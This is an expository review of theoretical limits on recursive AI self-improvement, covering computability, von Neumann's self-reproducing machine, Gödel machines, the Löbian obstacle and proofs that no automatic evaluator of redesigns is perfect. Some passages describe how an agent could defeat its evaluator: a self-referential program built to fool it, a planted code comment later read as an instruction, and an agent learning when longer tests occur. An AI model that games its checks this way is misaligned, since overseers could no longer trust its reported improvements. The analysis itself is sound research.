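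The brain's limited time and memory restrict even a person's ability to follow the steps of a computation, as Goldfeder and colleagues objected. According to *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), real human computation belongs to a much more restricted class than a Turing machine's, so an AI could far surpass people in practice without computing anything a Turing machine can't.

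If Deutsch is right, people and AI systems differ only in quantities such as speed and memory. That doesn't settle whether an agent's skills can grow without bound, because skills depend on both. For example, a person won't live long enough to grasp an explanation that would take them ten thousand years to understand, even if they could grasp it in principle.

### What self-revision cannot compute

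Lu's main theorem shows that an agent that keeps rewriting itself can't come to decide things that were uncomputable for it at the start. This addresses a narrower question than whether the agent could acquire unbounded skills.

The theorem needs two definitions. An *oracle* for a set of numbers $A$ is a black box that correctly answers every question of the form "is this number in $A$?" It stands for whatever outside help the agent has, such as a database or a teacher. A set $B$ is *computable from $A$* if some program that can consult the oracle for $A$ always stops with the right answer to "is this number in $B$?" If $A$ is a simple set like the even numbers, the oracle is no help, since a program could work out the answers itself. Lu writes $\mathcal{C}(A)$ for the collection of sets computable from $A$. Numbers can encode texts, pictures or programs, so sets of numbers can represent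 any yes-or-no task.

The proof goes as follows:

1. Write down the agent's complete state $s$ as one finite string. It includes the model, the scaffold, the memory, the evaluator and the improver.
2. Assume the agent's revisions are *effective*, meaning that some program with access to $A$ can carry out each step, $s_{t+1} = T^A(s_t)$. A step may rewrite the improver. The new improver is then simply part of the next string.
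3. Write one fixed program that starts from the agent's first state, applies $T^A$ again and again, and prints the agent's answer when it arrives.
4. If the agent always reaches the right answer about some set $D$, so does the fixed program. So $D$ was computable from $A$ all along.

A single fixed program can imitate the agent's whole history of revisions, however many there are and even if the number differs from one question to the next. This holds whether the agent improves the part of itself that makes improvements, or the part that improves that part.

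Some tasks are therefore permanently out of reach. The best known is the *halting problem*, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. If a program H always answered correctly, someone could write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then stops if H predicts that D will run forever and runs forever if H predicts that D will stop. H is wrong about D either way, so no such H exists. The same argument works for programs that consult an oracle for $A$. Their halting problem, written $A'$, is never in $\mathcal{C}(A)$, so effective self-revision cannot solve it.

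An agent cannot escape this limit by switching programs for each question. For any single yes-or-no question, either the program that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" is correct, so an agent that always picked the right one could answer every such question. But the picking is part of the process, so it must also be computable from $A$.

Outside help can increase the range of problems the agent can decide. If tests, experiments or people supply answers from another set $E$, the agent can decide at most what is computable from $A$ and $E$ together. An agent can gain this ability by forwarding its questions to a stronger oracle, without changing its own code. A finite file never has this effect, however useful it is, because a programmer could have copied it into the original program. So a digital model trained on finite data, working without further help, can compute only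 what ordinary computers can.

### Why this is not a ceiling on practical ability

Lu's theorem puts "no quantitative upper bound on practical improvement". It doesn't imply that self-revision is useless, that all agents with the same resources perform equally well, that the number of useful improvements is finite, or that people have to help. An abstract of the paper presents the result as a limit on "a broad class of recursive-improvement narratives", which is easy to mistake for a ceiling on AI, but Lu explicitly rejects that reading.

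$\mathcal{C}(A)$ is enormous. Even with no useful oracle, it contains perfect play in chess and Go, because a program could in principle search every line of those games. A program that lists all possible Lean proofs in order of length would eventually have found the proof about the matrix multiplication exponent, though it would probably have taken longer than the stars will last. The theorem has no bearing on improvements within $\mathcal{C}(A)$, which include everything that separates a good mathematician from that program.

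Lu gives a simple example of an agent that improves forever without becoming able to compute anything new. The agent has a slow method for some task. In its spare time, it works out the answers for the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on and stores them in a table, so the range of questions it can answer quickly grows forever. Lu's model puts no limit on memory, so the table always fits. On a real machine, the $2^n$ limit applies long before the limits of computability do.

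Yampolskiy's argument that a program can't gain abilities by modifying itself makes the mistake Lu warns against. Suppose a program that can't solve some problem rewrites itself into one that can. The rewriting could count as part of solving the problem, so the original program could solve it after all, which is a contradiction. The conclusion is correct if "can't solve" means "will never solve, even after any amount of self-revision", but then the premise already assumes it. If "can't solve" means "can't solve within an hour", there is no contradiction, because the program might spend a year rewriting itself and then solve such problems in a minute each.

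Lu's experiments show that self-revision can also be a poor way to improve. In small simulated tasks, a program that kept revising the order of its questions to a teacher adapted when the common questions changed. But a simple fixed rule, which always picked the question that would settle the largest number of sampled cases, did better after the change. In the larger version of the task, the fixed rule could answer 53% of inputs on average, compared with 50% for the self-revising program, and used about a ninth of the computing time. The tasks are too artificial for us to learn much about coding agents from them.

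### Undecidable problems and superintelligence

In 2012 the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann used computability theory to argue against superintelligence itself. He models a developing mind as an endless series of finite machines, each inheriting some of its predecessor's states. No algorithm has to generate the series, so the design of new machines can introduce uncomputable information. With the right information, such a system could solve the halting problem, and there are infinitely many levels of ability above that.

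Wiedermann then places human intelligence no higher than $\Sigma_2$, a level of the *arithmetical hierarchy*. *Hypercomputation* explains that Stephen Kleene created this hierarchy by sorting statements about whole numbers into levels. A statement's level depends on how "there is" and "for all" alternate in it. "There is a step at which this program stops" is on the first level, $\Sigma_1$. "There is a step after which this program never prints another 1" is on the second, $\Sigma_2$, because it means that there is a step such that, for all later steps, the program prints no 1.

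Faster computers don't help a system climb this hierarchy. Wiedermann illustrates this with the *busy beaver* problem, which is to find the most steps a Turing machine with a given number of states can run before it stops, excluding machines that never stop. The record is 47,176,870 steps for five states and more than $10^{2879}$ for six, and in the long run the numbers grow faster than any computable function. In Yampolskiy's summary of the conclusion, machines beyond Turing's limit may be possible in theory, but nobody can build them because the information they need is uncomputable. Future AI will solve the problems people can solve, only much faster and more reliably.

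Wiedermann's argument is weakest in its definition of superintelligence, which requires solving problems that a human mind could not solve even in principle. I. J. Good required only that a machine far surpass people at intellectual work, and a machine that does everything people can do "much faster and more reliably" might well qualify. It is also doubtful that human minds belong at $\Sigma_2$. Wiedermann offers this as a thesis, not a theorem, and if the physical Church-Turing thesis is true, no brain can decide every case of even the halting problem.

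Yampolskiy accepts that undecidable problems will stay undecidable, but replies that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve them, since there are solvable problems at every level of difficulty. An agent could keep solving harder problems forever without having to solve the halting problem. An undecidable problem also has many solvable cases. No program can determine, for every program, whether it stops, but programmers work this out for particular programs every day, and a better agent could do so for more of them.

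## Whether a machine can build something more complex than itself

An agent that moves on to ever harder problems will eventually need successors more complex than itself, if only because they will need more memory. People have long suspected that no machine can build something more complex than itself. A car factory is far more complex than a car, and a lathe is more complex than the screws it cuts.

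In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann spelled out the argument that a machine can only build something simpler than itself. To build another machine, it must contain a complete description of that machine, plus the equipment to read the description and carry it out. The builder would therefore be more complex than its product, and complexity would fall with each generation of self-redesigning agents.

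Organisms produce offspring as complex as themselves, and over long periods of evolution their descendants have become more complex. Von Neumann wanted to know how a machine could do the same.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a tank of loose parts, with about a dozen kinds of part and plenty of each. The machine can catch parts and join them, and it has three components. The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine that can be assembled from these parts and builds that machine. The copier, B, duplicates a description without acting on it. The controller, C, runs A and B in the right order. The description is itself a chain of parts, which works like a punched tape.

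Call the three components together D, and write a description of D, called $I_D$. With $I_D$ inserted, the machine works as follows:

1. C has A read $I_D$ and build a new D from the loose parts.
2. C has B make a copy of $I_D$.
3. C inserts the copy into the new D and releases it.

The tank now contains two identical machines, each with its own description.

$I_D$ describes only D, which was complete before anyone wrote $I_D$. This avoids an infinite regress in which the description would have to include a description of itself. A follows the tape as instructions, while B copies it mark by mark, whatever the marks mean, so the offspring gets its own $I_D$.

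Cells also use DNA in both ways. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene and the copier to the duplication of genetic material, five years before biologists worked out the structure of DNA. He also recognized that the comparison is inexact, because a real gene probably gives only general cues, not a complete description of the organism.

Offspring differ from their parent when the description on the tape changes. If the tape describes D plus another device F, such as a clock, the machine reproduces itself and also makes clocks. If an error alters the part of the tape about F, the offspring make a different device, F′, and still reproduce as well as before. F′ may be more complex than F, for example if the error repeats a stretch of tape. An error in the part about D usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce. Similarly, a coding agent that edits the part of its scaffold that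 makes edits could lose the ability to make further ones.

The original suspicion was partly right. Von Neumann accepted that a larger product needs a longer description, which has to come from somewhere, so the maker and its tape together are no simpler than what they build. But the constructor doesn't have to grow. The same A can build a clock or a cathedral, depending on the tape. In von Neumann's scheme, the additions to the tape come from chance or from whoever writes it, since A, B and C never compose anything new. (How much new information a closed loop can produce is a separate question.)

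Taylor and Dorin (2020), in *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, describe von Neumann's work as the first significant theory of self-reproducing machines. They say it covers machines that both manufacture a wide variety of products and evolve to become more complex. Simple self-reproducing systems followed in hardware and software in the 1950s.

### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann concluded that machines above a minimum level of complexity can build their equals or something more complex, while machines below it can build only machines simpler than themselves. He thought the threshold was probably in the millions of parts.

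The self-reproducing machine is good evidence for the upper half of this claim. The lower half is a conjecture, and von Neumann said only that complexity is "probably degenerative" at low levels. He never defined complexity, so the threshold has no exact value. The threshold also depends on what counts as a part. If the tank contained finished robot arms and computers, a machine made of half a dozen parts might reproduce itself. Von Neumann planned three more models of self-reproduction, but according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he is not known to have completed any work on them before his death.

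Von Neumann's threshold is also much easier to meet than the one Hall proposed for unlimited self-improvement. A machine above it can build a better successor if it has a description of one, but it might copy itself for a billion years without ever coming across such a description.

### Ashby's objection

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer in the study of control and feedback in machines and animals, doubted that a machine could change itself at all. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019) reports that he coined the term "self-organizing system" in 1947 to show that a strictly deterministic machine could change its own organisation. But in *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), Ashby argued that no machine does so.

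The statistician Cosma Shalizi summarises the argument in a notebook entry, *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*. By a machine's "organization", Ashby means the rule that takes its present state to its next one. If the machine seems to change this rule whenever it enters certain states, we have described the rule wrongly. The full rule is "do this in these states and that in those", and it never changes. If an outside input changes the rule, the rule does change, but the machine didn't change it by itself. If we then count the source of the input as part of the machine, the larger machine again has one fixed rule.

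In state $s$, the machine follows rule $f_{r(s)}$, where $r(s)$ is the rule it selects in that state. Its next state is $g(s) = f_{r(s)}(s)$, and the function $g$ is fixed.

When a coding agent rewrites its scaffold, it edits code held in memory, which is part of the computer's state like any other data. The chip fetches and executes instructions in the same way before and after the edit, so by Ashby's definition the computer has not changed its organisation. If we treat the scaffold alone as the system, its rule has changed, but the model and the chip changed it from outside. The argument also applies to an agent that designs a new chip, because the laws of physics then serve as the fixed rule.

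Ashby was right that a machine cannot change its own rule, but this barely limits the agent. A universal computer follows one fixed rule whatever program it runs, and Lu's proof, which rests on the same idea, sets no limit on practical improvement. Ashby's 1947 paper also explains why the agent seems to change its rule: some variables stay constant for long periods and then jump. If the agent's code stayed the same all week and changed on Friday, an observer would see one rule before Friday and another after. Shalizi doubts that Ashby's definition is what most people mean by self-organisation.

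The objection matters more for the change Ashby cared about, from a bad organisation to a good one. Berrisford (2017), in *More on self-organisation varieties*, reports Ashby's conclusion that no machine can make this change by itself, though it can appear to when it is coupled to a second machine. Ashby's own device, the homeostat, worked this way. In an introduction to a reprint of Ashby's paper, Jeffrey Goldstein attributes the homeostat's new behaviour to an upper level that reset the lower level's connections at random. The lower level had no tendency to reorganise itself. In a coding agent, the evaluator and the editing loop correspond to the upper level. The agent can rewrite those too, but then something else has to make and judge that change.

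### Cellular automata that change their rules

In *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016) tested what coupling to an outside system can add. They used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, a rule determines each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, so a rule is a list of eight outputs, and there are 256 possible rules.

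A row of $w$ cells has $2^w$ possible states. If the row follows a fixed rule and nothing disturbs it, its states must start to repeat within $2^w$ steps. Adams and colleagues call this limit the Poincaré recurrence time. They define a system's evolution as *unbounded* if its sequence of states or rules runs longer than this without repeating. They call it *innovative* if no isolated row of the same width, under any fixed rule, could produce the same sequence of states. They call a system that meets both conditions *open-ended*, a third meaning of the term besides Chen's and Hughes's.

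The definition requires interacting subsystems because an isolated finite row of cells can't go longer than its recurrence time without repeating. This follows from arithmetic rather than experiment. The definition uses "unbounded" very loosely, since a row of three cells, which has eight states, qualifies if it takes nine steps to repeat.

In the experiments, an "organism" row changed its rule at every step in one of three ways:

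- **State-dependent:** the new rule depended on the organism's state, its current rule and the state of a separate "environment" row. The program counted each triplet in both rows. If a triplet in the organism was at least as common there as in the environment, the program flipped the rule's output for that triplet.
- **Environment only:** the organism's new rule was a direct copy of the eight cells of its environment.
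- **Random:** each of the rule's eight outputs flipped with a probability of one half.

The environment row itself always followed a fixed rule. The table gives the percentage of sampled runs that were open-ended, which was zero with a fixed rule.

| Organism's width | State-dependent, equal environment | State-dependent, environment 2.5 times as wide | Environment only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
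| 3 | 0.02 | 28.14 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 9.65 | 11.54 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.41 | 8.64 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 5.82 | 0.27 | 0.005 |
| 7 | 1.06 | 5.34 | 0.70 | 0.0005 |

Adams and colleagues favour the state-dependent method because it is the only one of the three that can be scaled up. Enlarging the organism's environment produced more open-ended runs without any change to the method. The other two methods did well in small organisms but produced no open-ended runs at a width of eight.

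The comparison is slightly unfair to the environment-only method. Its environment always had eight cells, so it ran through at most 256 states before repeating, and 256 steps is the limit that an eight-cell organism must exceed. The state-dependent organism could have a larger environment because its method compares frequencies, which works at any width. That is an advantage, but five widths provide little evidence about large systems. Even with the widest environment, the share of open-ended runs under the state-dependent method fell from 28% to 5% as the organism grew.

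A follow-up by the lead author, *The Effects of Interaction Functions Between Two Cellular Automata* (Adams, 2021), makes the result look more fragile. Adams let both rows change their rules and tested only rows of three cells. No run was open-ended when the rules depended on both rows' states, or when each row's rule depended only on the other row's state. Some runs were open-ended when the program randomly chose at each step which states the rule would depend on. Ashby would have counted that random choice as an outside input.

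None of these automata performs a task, so the experiments measure how long a system avoids repeating itself, not whether it gets better at anything. Adams and colleagues say that their definitions don't require the states to become more complex. The whole system is also finite. An organism and an environment of three cells each, with 256 possible rules for the organism, have 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 joint states, so under the state-dependent method the pair must return to an earlier joint state within that many steps.

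### Automata that write their own successors

A machine can avoid this repetition without any environment if it keeps growing. For example, a computer with unlimited memory can count upward forever without returning to an earlier state. In 2007 Jiří Wiedermann, who later argued against superintelligence, studied a line of machines that grows in this way. He called them autopoietic, or self-producing, automata. *Deterministic Autopoietic Automata* (Fürer, 2009) restates his results and shows that they hold even if the machines never make a random or arbitrary choice.

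An autopoietic automaton is a finite machine whose own program is written on its input tape. In its working mode, it reads symbols from an outside stream and writes responses. In its reproducing mode, it reads its program and writes a program, possibly a different one, on a second tape. When it finishes, it keeps running and a new automaton starts, with the second tape as its program. If that tape doesn't contain a valid program, the new automaton stops. An autopoietic automaton can rewrite its description systematically, whereas von Neumann's copier could change a description only by mistake.

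One theorem is that a line of these automata, each building the next, can simulate any Turing machine that keeps exchanging symbols with the outside world. The first automaton simulates the Turing machine while it uses one square of tape. Each time the Turing machine moves to a new square, the current automaton builds a successor with roughly three times as many working states, because the new square can hold a 0, a 1 or a blank. After 20 more squares, the automaton has about 3.5 billion times as many working states as the first. Every automaton in the line is finite, but there is no limit to how large they become.

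If complexity means the number of parts, this proves that a machine can build a more complex successor, which can do the same, and so on forever. But if it means the length of the shortest description, the successors gain almost nothing, since the twenty-first is just "the first, with the tripling recipe applied 20 times". Another of the theorems confirms that no machine in the line can compute anything a Turing machine can't.

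Fürer also proves that no program can determine, for every automaton, whether its line of successors will continue forever. In the proof, a line of automata imitates a given Turing machine, producing a new automaton as it goes, and ends if the Turing machine stops. A program that could tell whether any such line continues forever would therefore solve the halting problem.

One theorem is that a single automaton can have every autopoietic automaton among its descendants. The ancestor starts a line of machines, each carrying an inactive copy of one automaton from a list of all possible automata. When a machine in this line reads a 0 from the input stream, it produces a successor that carries the next automaton on the list. When it reads a 1, it produces the automaton it carries, without the list-making machinery. To get the thousandth automaton, an operator feeds in 999 zeros and then a one.

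So the ancestor can have descendants far more complex than itself, including the best autopoietic automaton for any given task, if there is one. But they also include all the useless ones, and the ancestor has no way to tell them apart. The choice depends entirely on when the 1 arrives, so whoever sends it has to know which automaton is worth having. A self-improving agent would have to make that choice with its own evaluator.

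The search would also take far too long, because the number of possible descriptions doubles with every extra bit. Evolution and engineers avoid this by making small changes to designs that already work. This helps only if good designs tend to be similar to other good designs, and the theorem doesn't show whether they are.

These models also ignore limits on materials. Von Neumann's tank never runs out of parts, and he left energy out of his first design. A real agent would need more memory to hold new states, but Wiedermann's automata gain them without using any resources, even when each generation needs three times as many as the last.

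## How an agent could know that a redesign is an improvement

An agent that can build more complex successors still needs an evaluator to pick out the better ones. The evaluator must be more reliable for repeated redesign than for a single change, because mistakes accumulate. Suppose 99% of the changes the coding agent's evaluator accepts are improvements, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that ten accepted changes are all improvements is about 90%. For a hundred changes it is about 37%, and for a thousand about one in 23,000.

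One bad change may do little harm, and a later one may undo it. A bad change to the evaluator is much worse, because every later version then relies on the damaged evaluator. Yampolskiy compares the build-up of bugs in self-improving software to the build-up of mutations in living things. Bugs that do no obvious harm are hard to detect, so they pass from one generation to the next until enough accumulate to make the software misjudge its own successors.

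To keep the total risk low over an endless series of changes, the risk per change has to shrink. If the first change has a 1% chance of being a mistake, the next 0.5%, the next 0.25% and so on, the chance of ever making a mistake is at most 2%. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) similarly limits the total risk over a whole run, using statistical tests in place of proofs. But each round then needs somewhat more test data than the last, and far more if the gains are shrinking, because a gain half as large takes about four times as much data to detect.

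Testing how a successor behaves today isn't enough either. Two versions of the coding agent could give identical answers to every bug report and still produce different successors, for example if one has a comment in its code that its editing routine will later read as an instruction. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) therefore models redesign as an operation on a program's code, whose result can depend on more than what the program computes. It examines whether a safety guarantee that holds for one version will hold for later ones.

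It may also be unclear what "better" means. Yampolskiy asks how to compare two programs when one is better at chess and the other at poker, and points out that nobody knows how to test for intelligence above the tester's own level. In some fields, it is easy to judge work beyond one's own ability. A weak chess player can see who won a game between stronger players, and a proof checker can confirm a proof that it could never have found. A research plan that will take ten years to produce results is much harder to judge.

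### The Gödel machine

The strictest test of a redesign is a mathematical proof. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed an agent that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, which doesn't have to be good, and a program that searches for proofs. It also has a utility function, which is typically the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life at time $T$:

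$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau=\text{now}}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

This settles the question about chess and poker, since the machine values each game by the reward it brings.

The proofs start from axioms that describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory, what resources each instruction uses, which inputs count as rewards, and whatever the designers know about the environment. The axioms also describe the machine's initial program in full. This causes no infinite regress, for the same reason that von Neumann's machine could carry its own description.

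The machine then works as follows:

1. While the problem solver deals with the world, the proof searcher tries out small programs that generate proofs. They can extend a proof only with an axiom, a valid inference or an observed fact about the machine's memory, so they can't slip in a false step.
2. These programs also write candidate rewrites. Schmidhuber calls the current candidate *switchprog*.
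3. The searcher looks for a proof that running switchprog at a certain time $t_1$ gives higher utility than leaving the software as it is.
4. If it finds one, the machine checks that there is still time before $t_1$, waits, and hands control to switchprog, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

If the agent keeps its current software, it continues searching for rewrites, so the utility of keeping it already includes any better rewrite the search might find later. A proof that switching now has higher utility therefore also shows that waiting for a better rewrite isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber calls this the Global Optimality Theorem. The agent's proof also covers the rewrite's effects on later rewrites, because those affect the expected reward too.

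Some of these proofs could be easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes almost no time to carry out, the machine may be able to prove that making the rewrite has higher utility than not making it, without calculating either utility.

"Globally optimal" here means optimal relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial proof searcher. It doesn't imply that the result is the best possible agent, or that the machine will ever rewrite itself. If an axiom about the environment is false, the machine can validly prove that a harmful rewrite is an improvement. An axiom that assumes very little, such as "some computer program generates the environment", is more likely to be true, but the machine can prove less from it. To prove that a change will help it next year, the coding agent would need axioms about the bug reports that customers will send next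 year.

The search is also extremely slow. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives each proof-generating program a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. In a language with ten instructions, a program of 50 instructions gets a share of about $10^{-50}$, so the search can take about $10^{50}$ times as long as running that program alone. The searcher is still called "optimal" because this factor stays the same as the problems get harder. Schmidhuber hopes the machine will find a short proof early on that lets it replace the searcher with a faster one. Zhang and colleagues say such designs remain notoriously difficult to build.

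Even with unlimited computing power, the machine would have to ignore any improvement it couldn't prove to be one. Gödel showed that some true statements can't be proved from any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that is strong enough for arithmetic. Schmidhuber replies that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either". This is unconvincing, because humans do a great deal without proofs. For example, an engineer can try ten designs and keep the one that works best.

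Yampolskiy mentions another difficulty, the procrastination paradox. If a change would be just as good later, the machine might put it off forever. Schmidhuber's alternative version of the machine makes a change as soon as it proves that changing now is at least as good as waiting, so it can act when the two are tied.

### The Löbian obstacle

A more basic problem arises when an agent tries to approve a successor that will also act on proofs. Suppose both use the same formal system $S$ (the same axioms and rules of inference), and the successor will take an action $b$ once it has proved "$b$ is safe". The agent can't examine all these actions in advance, and wouldn't need a more capable successor if it could. So it tries to prove in general that, for any $b$, if $S$ proves that $b$ is safe, then $b$ is safe.

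In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that rules this out. $S$ can prove "if $S$ proves $B$, then $B$" only if it can prove $B$. Let $\Box X$ mean "$S$ proves $X$" and $B$ mean "$b$ is safe". The proof starts by assuming that $S$ proves $\Box B \to B$.

1. Gödel's method gives a sentence $L$ that is equivalent to "if $S$ proves $L$, then $B$", or $\Box L \to B$.
2. If $S$ proves $L$, it also proves $\Box L$, because it can check its own proofs. From these two it can prove $B$. $S$ can follow this argument too, so it proves $\Box L \to \Box B$.
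3. Combining this with the assumption, $S$ proves $\Box L \to B$.
4. But that is equivalent to $L$, so $S$ has now proved $L$. It therefore proves $\Box L$ and, by step 3, $B$.

The argument holds whether or not $b$ is safe. If $S$ could prove that all its own proofs are sound, it could therefore prove that every action is safe, and that 0 = 1. This is called the *Löbian obstacle*. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes it as an inability to form a certain kind of trust. Agents "tile" if they can approve successors like themselves, as identical tiles cover a floor.

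*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the agent can't even affirm that its present reasoning is sound, so the problem exists before it changes anything. The same problem seems to affect Schmidhuber's example of the faster proof searcher. Finding proofs sooner is worthwhile only if acting on them is a good idea, and the machine can't prove that in general.

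An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system than its own. If its system is $S$ plus the axiom "whatever $S$ proves is true", it can approve a successor that uses plain $S$. But that successor can only approve one that uses a still weaker system. An agent that starts with ten such axioms, each stating that whatever the system below it proves is true, can have ten generations of successors, the last of which uses plain $S$. Self-improvement can't continue forever this way, because each generation loses an axiom.

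Limiting the length of proofs doesn't help much. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) presents Andrew Critch's version of Löb's theorem, which holds for proofs of bounded length. It also gives a useful application, a program that cooperates with another only if it finds a short enough proof that the other will cooperate. When two copies of this program meet, the theorem implies that both find such a proof if the length limit is high enough, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's.

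Researchers have proposed several ways round the obstacle:

- **Use a weaker notion than truth.** *Paradoxes of rational agency* adds a notion of "assertibility" to the formal system, so that agents can act on what is assertible. It also cites two constructions of an endless series of agents in which each can justify activating the next, and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power.
- **Change the logic of belief.** *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the problem to three common assumptions: agents believe the consequences of their beliefs, believe that they hold those beliefs, and believe whatever their logic can prove. Together with self-referential sentences, these imply Löb's theorem. The paper proposes two logics that avoid it.
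- **Use expected utility in place of proof.** Demski, in *Understanding Trust*, sketches tiling results for agents that choose whatever they expect to give the best outcome.

None of these amounts to a working self-improving agent. The obstacle also applies only to agents that require a proof of their successor's reliability. A coding agent that runs its successor on 500 tests doesn't have to prove that the successor's reasoning is sound, but it also has no guarantee that it is.

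### Why no automatic evaluator is perfect

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic method of evaluating redesigns, whether or not it uses proofs, can approve all the improvements and nothing else.

They treat an agent as a program and give it a very simple score. $J(p)$ is 1 if program $p$, started on the input 0, eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise $J(p)$ is 0. A program $q$ is an improvement on $p$ if $J(q) > J(p)$. The evaluator $V$ reads the code of both programs and always stops with a decision. It is *sound* if it accepts only improvements and *complete* if it accepts every improvement. The proof that it can't be both is short:

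1. Let $p$ be a program that outputs 0, so $J(p) = 0$.
2. Write a program $q$ that runs $V$ on $p$ and on $q$'s own code. If $V$ accepts $q$, then $q$ outputs 0. If $V$ rejects $q$, then $q$ outputs 1.
3. If $V$ accepts $q$, then $J(q) = 0$, so $V$ has accepted a change that isn't an improvement.
4. If $V$ rejects $q$, then $J(q) = 1$, so $V$ has rejected a real improvement.

So $q$ is good if rejected and bad if accepted. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own code in this way, and the rest of the argument follows the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another.

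Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, by which no program can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute. Their proof gives the troublesome candidate explicitly, and they have formalised the main theorems in Lean.

No evaluator can do even the easier task of returning one improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contains one, even if it can read the code that generates the list. The list could start with a program $q$ that outputs 0 if the evaluator picks it and 1 if it doesn't, followed by endless copies of $p$. If the evaluator picks $q$, it has picked a program no better than $p$. If it picks a copy of $p$ or nothing, $q$ outputs 1, so the evaluator has missed an improvement.

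Randomness doesn't help. If an evaluator flips coins and is wrong at most a third of the time on every pair of programs, a deterministic program could try every possible sequence of flips and take the majority verdict, which would make it a perfect evaluator. Keeping the evaluator's code secret makes $q$ harder to write, but $q$ still exists. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because an agent can learn to predict the evaluator from its past decisions.

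Moser and colleagues exempt human judges, on the grounds that a person isn't a computable procedure that always stops. But if the physical Church-Turing thesis is true, a computer could in principle simulate a person who always decides within an hour, and the same construction would defeat that person too. People can still be useful judges because they bring in outside information and because no current system could write the program that exploits them perfectly.

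### Imperfect evaluators

The theorem rules out perfect evaluators but allows useful ones. An evaluator can be sound by rejecting every change or complete by accepting every change. Between these extremes, an agent can require soundness and accept that it will miss some good changes, as the Gödel machine does.

Moser and colleagues show that a sound evaluator based on proofs misses infinitely many improvements under their score. A program could list every change the evaluator accepts by going through all possible proofs in order, but no program can list all the true improvements, because it would have to recognise every program that runs forever. If the evaluator missed only finitely many improvements, a programmer could add them to the listing program by hand, and it would then list every true improvement, which no program can do.

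An evaluator can accept infinitely many improvements even if it misses infinitely many others. Lu's agent, which works out answers in its spare time and stores them in a table, could prove that each new entry is correct and saves time. A sound evaluator would let the agent continue forever, as long as the agent had enough memory. So imperfect evaluation doesn't by itself limit how skilled an agent can become, although a cautious evaluator may reject the most important changes.

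The other way to restore guarantees is to limit the test. Moser and colleagues define a bounded score that counts only answers given within $T$ steps, and they consider only a fixed number of proposals. The evaluator can then run each proposal for $T$ steps and return the first that beats the current agent. It never picks a program whose bounded score is below the current agent's, and it always finds a higher-scoring one if the proposals include one. The program $q$ is no longer a problem, because it would have to run the whole evaluation inside itself. That takes more than $T$ steps, so $q$ runs out of time and scores 0.

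These guarantees cover only the bounded score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which this score rises every time while the number of correct answers falls. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the agent starts by getting all of them right just after the deadline. In each update, it learns to do one more task in time and loses the ability to do another at all:

| Update | Right and in time (measured score) | Right but late | Wrong | Right at any time (true score) |
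|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The evaluator doesn't measure abilities that take longer than its time limit, even though it applies its own standard correctly and nobody is trying to fool it. Whether the agent has really got worse depends on how much its owner minds waiting. If late answers are worthless, the measured score is right and the agent has improved from useless to mediocre. But if the agent should eventually solve problems that take months, a one-hour test could select against the abilities it needs.

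Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally testing with a longer limit, which would expose the loss. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the agent learned when the longer tests would occur.

### Keeping the agent able to learn

Most evaluators judge a change by a finite number of examples. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies how many examples are needed to justify a change.

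Whether an agent can know that a redesign is an improvement depends on the *capacity* of its models, measured by the largest number of examples that the models can label in every possible way (the VC dimension). For example, an agent might learn to classify points on a line as positive or negative by fitting a polynomial, and redesign itself by using a higher degree. Polynomials of degree 19 or less can match any labelling of 20 different points, even a random one. If an agent using these polynomials has only 20 examples, a perfect fit is therefore no evidence that it has learned anything.

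Wang and colleagues consider all the models an agent could reach under its own rule for accepting changes. They prove that the agent can learn reliably from some fixed number of examples, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the combined capacity of these models is finite. If the capacity is $K$, with $n$ examples the measured error of every reachable model is probably within roughly $\sqrt{K/n}$ of its true error. If the capacity is infinite, then for any number of examples $n$ there are $2n$ points that the reachable models can label in every possible way. After seeing the labels of $n$ of them, the agent can't infer anything about the labels of the rest from its set of models alone.

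The limit on capacity has to cover all the versions an agent can reach together, not just each one separately. A version that consists of one fixed rule has a capacity of zero, but an agent that can switch between infinitely many such versions may be able to fit any data. Changes that don't affect which models the agent can reach matter much less. A better training algorithm can't make up for infinite capacity, and a faster chip that runs the same programs doesn't change the number of examples the agent needs.

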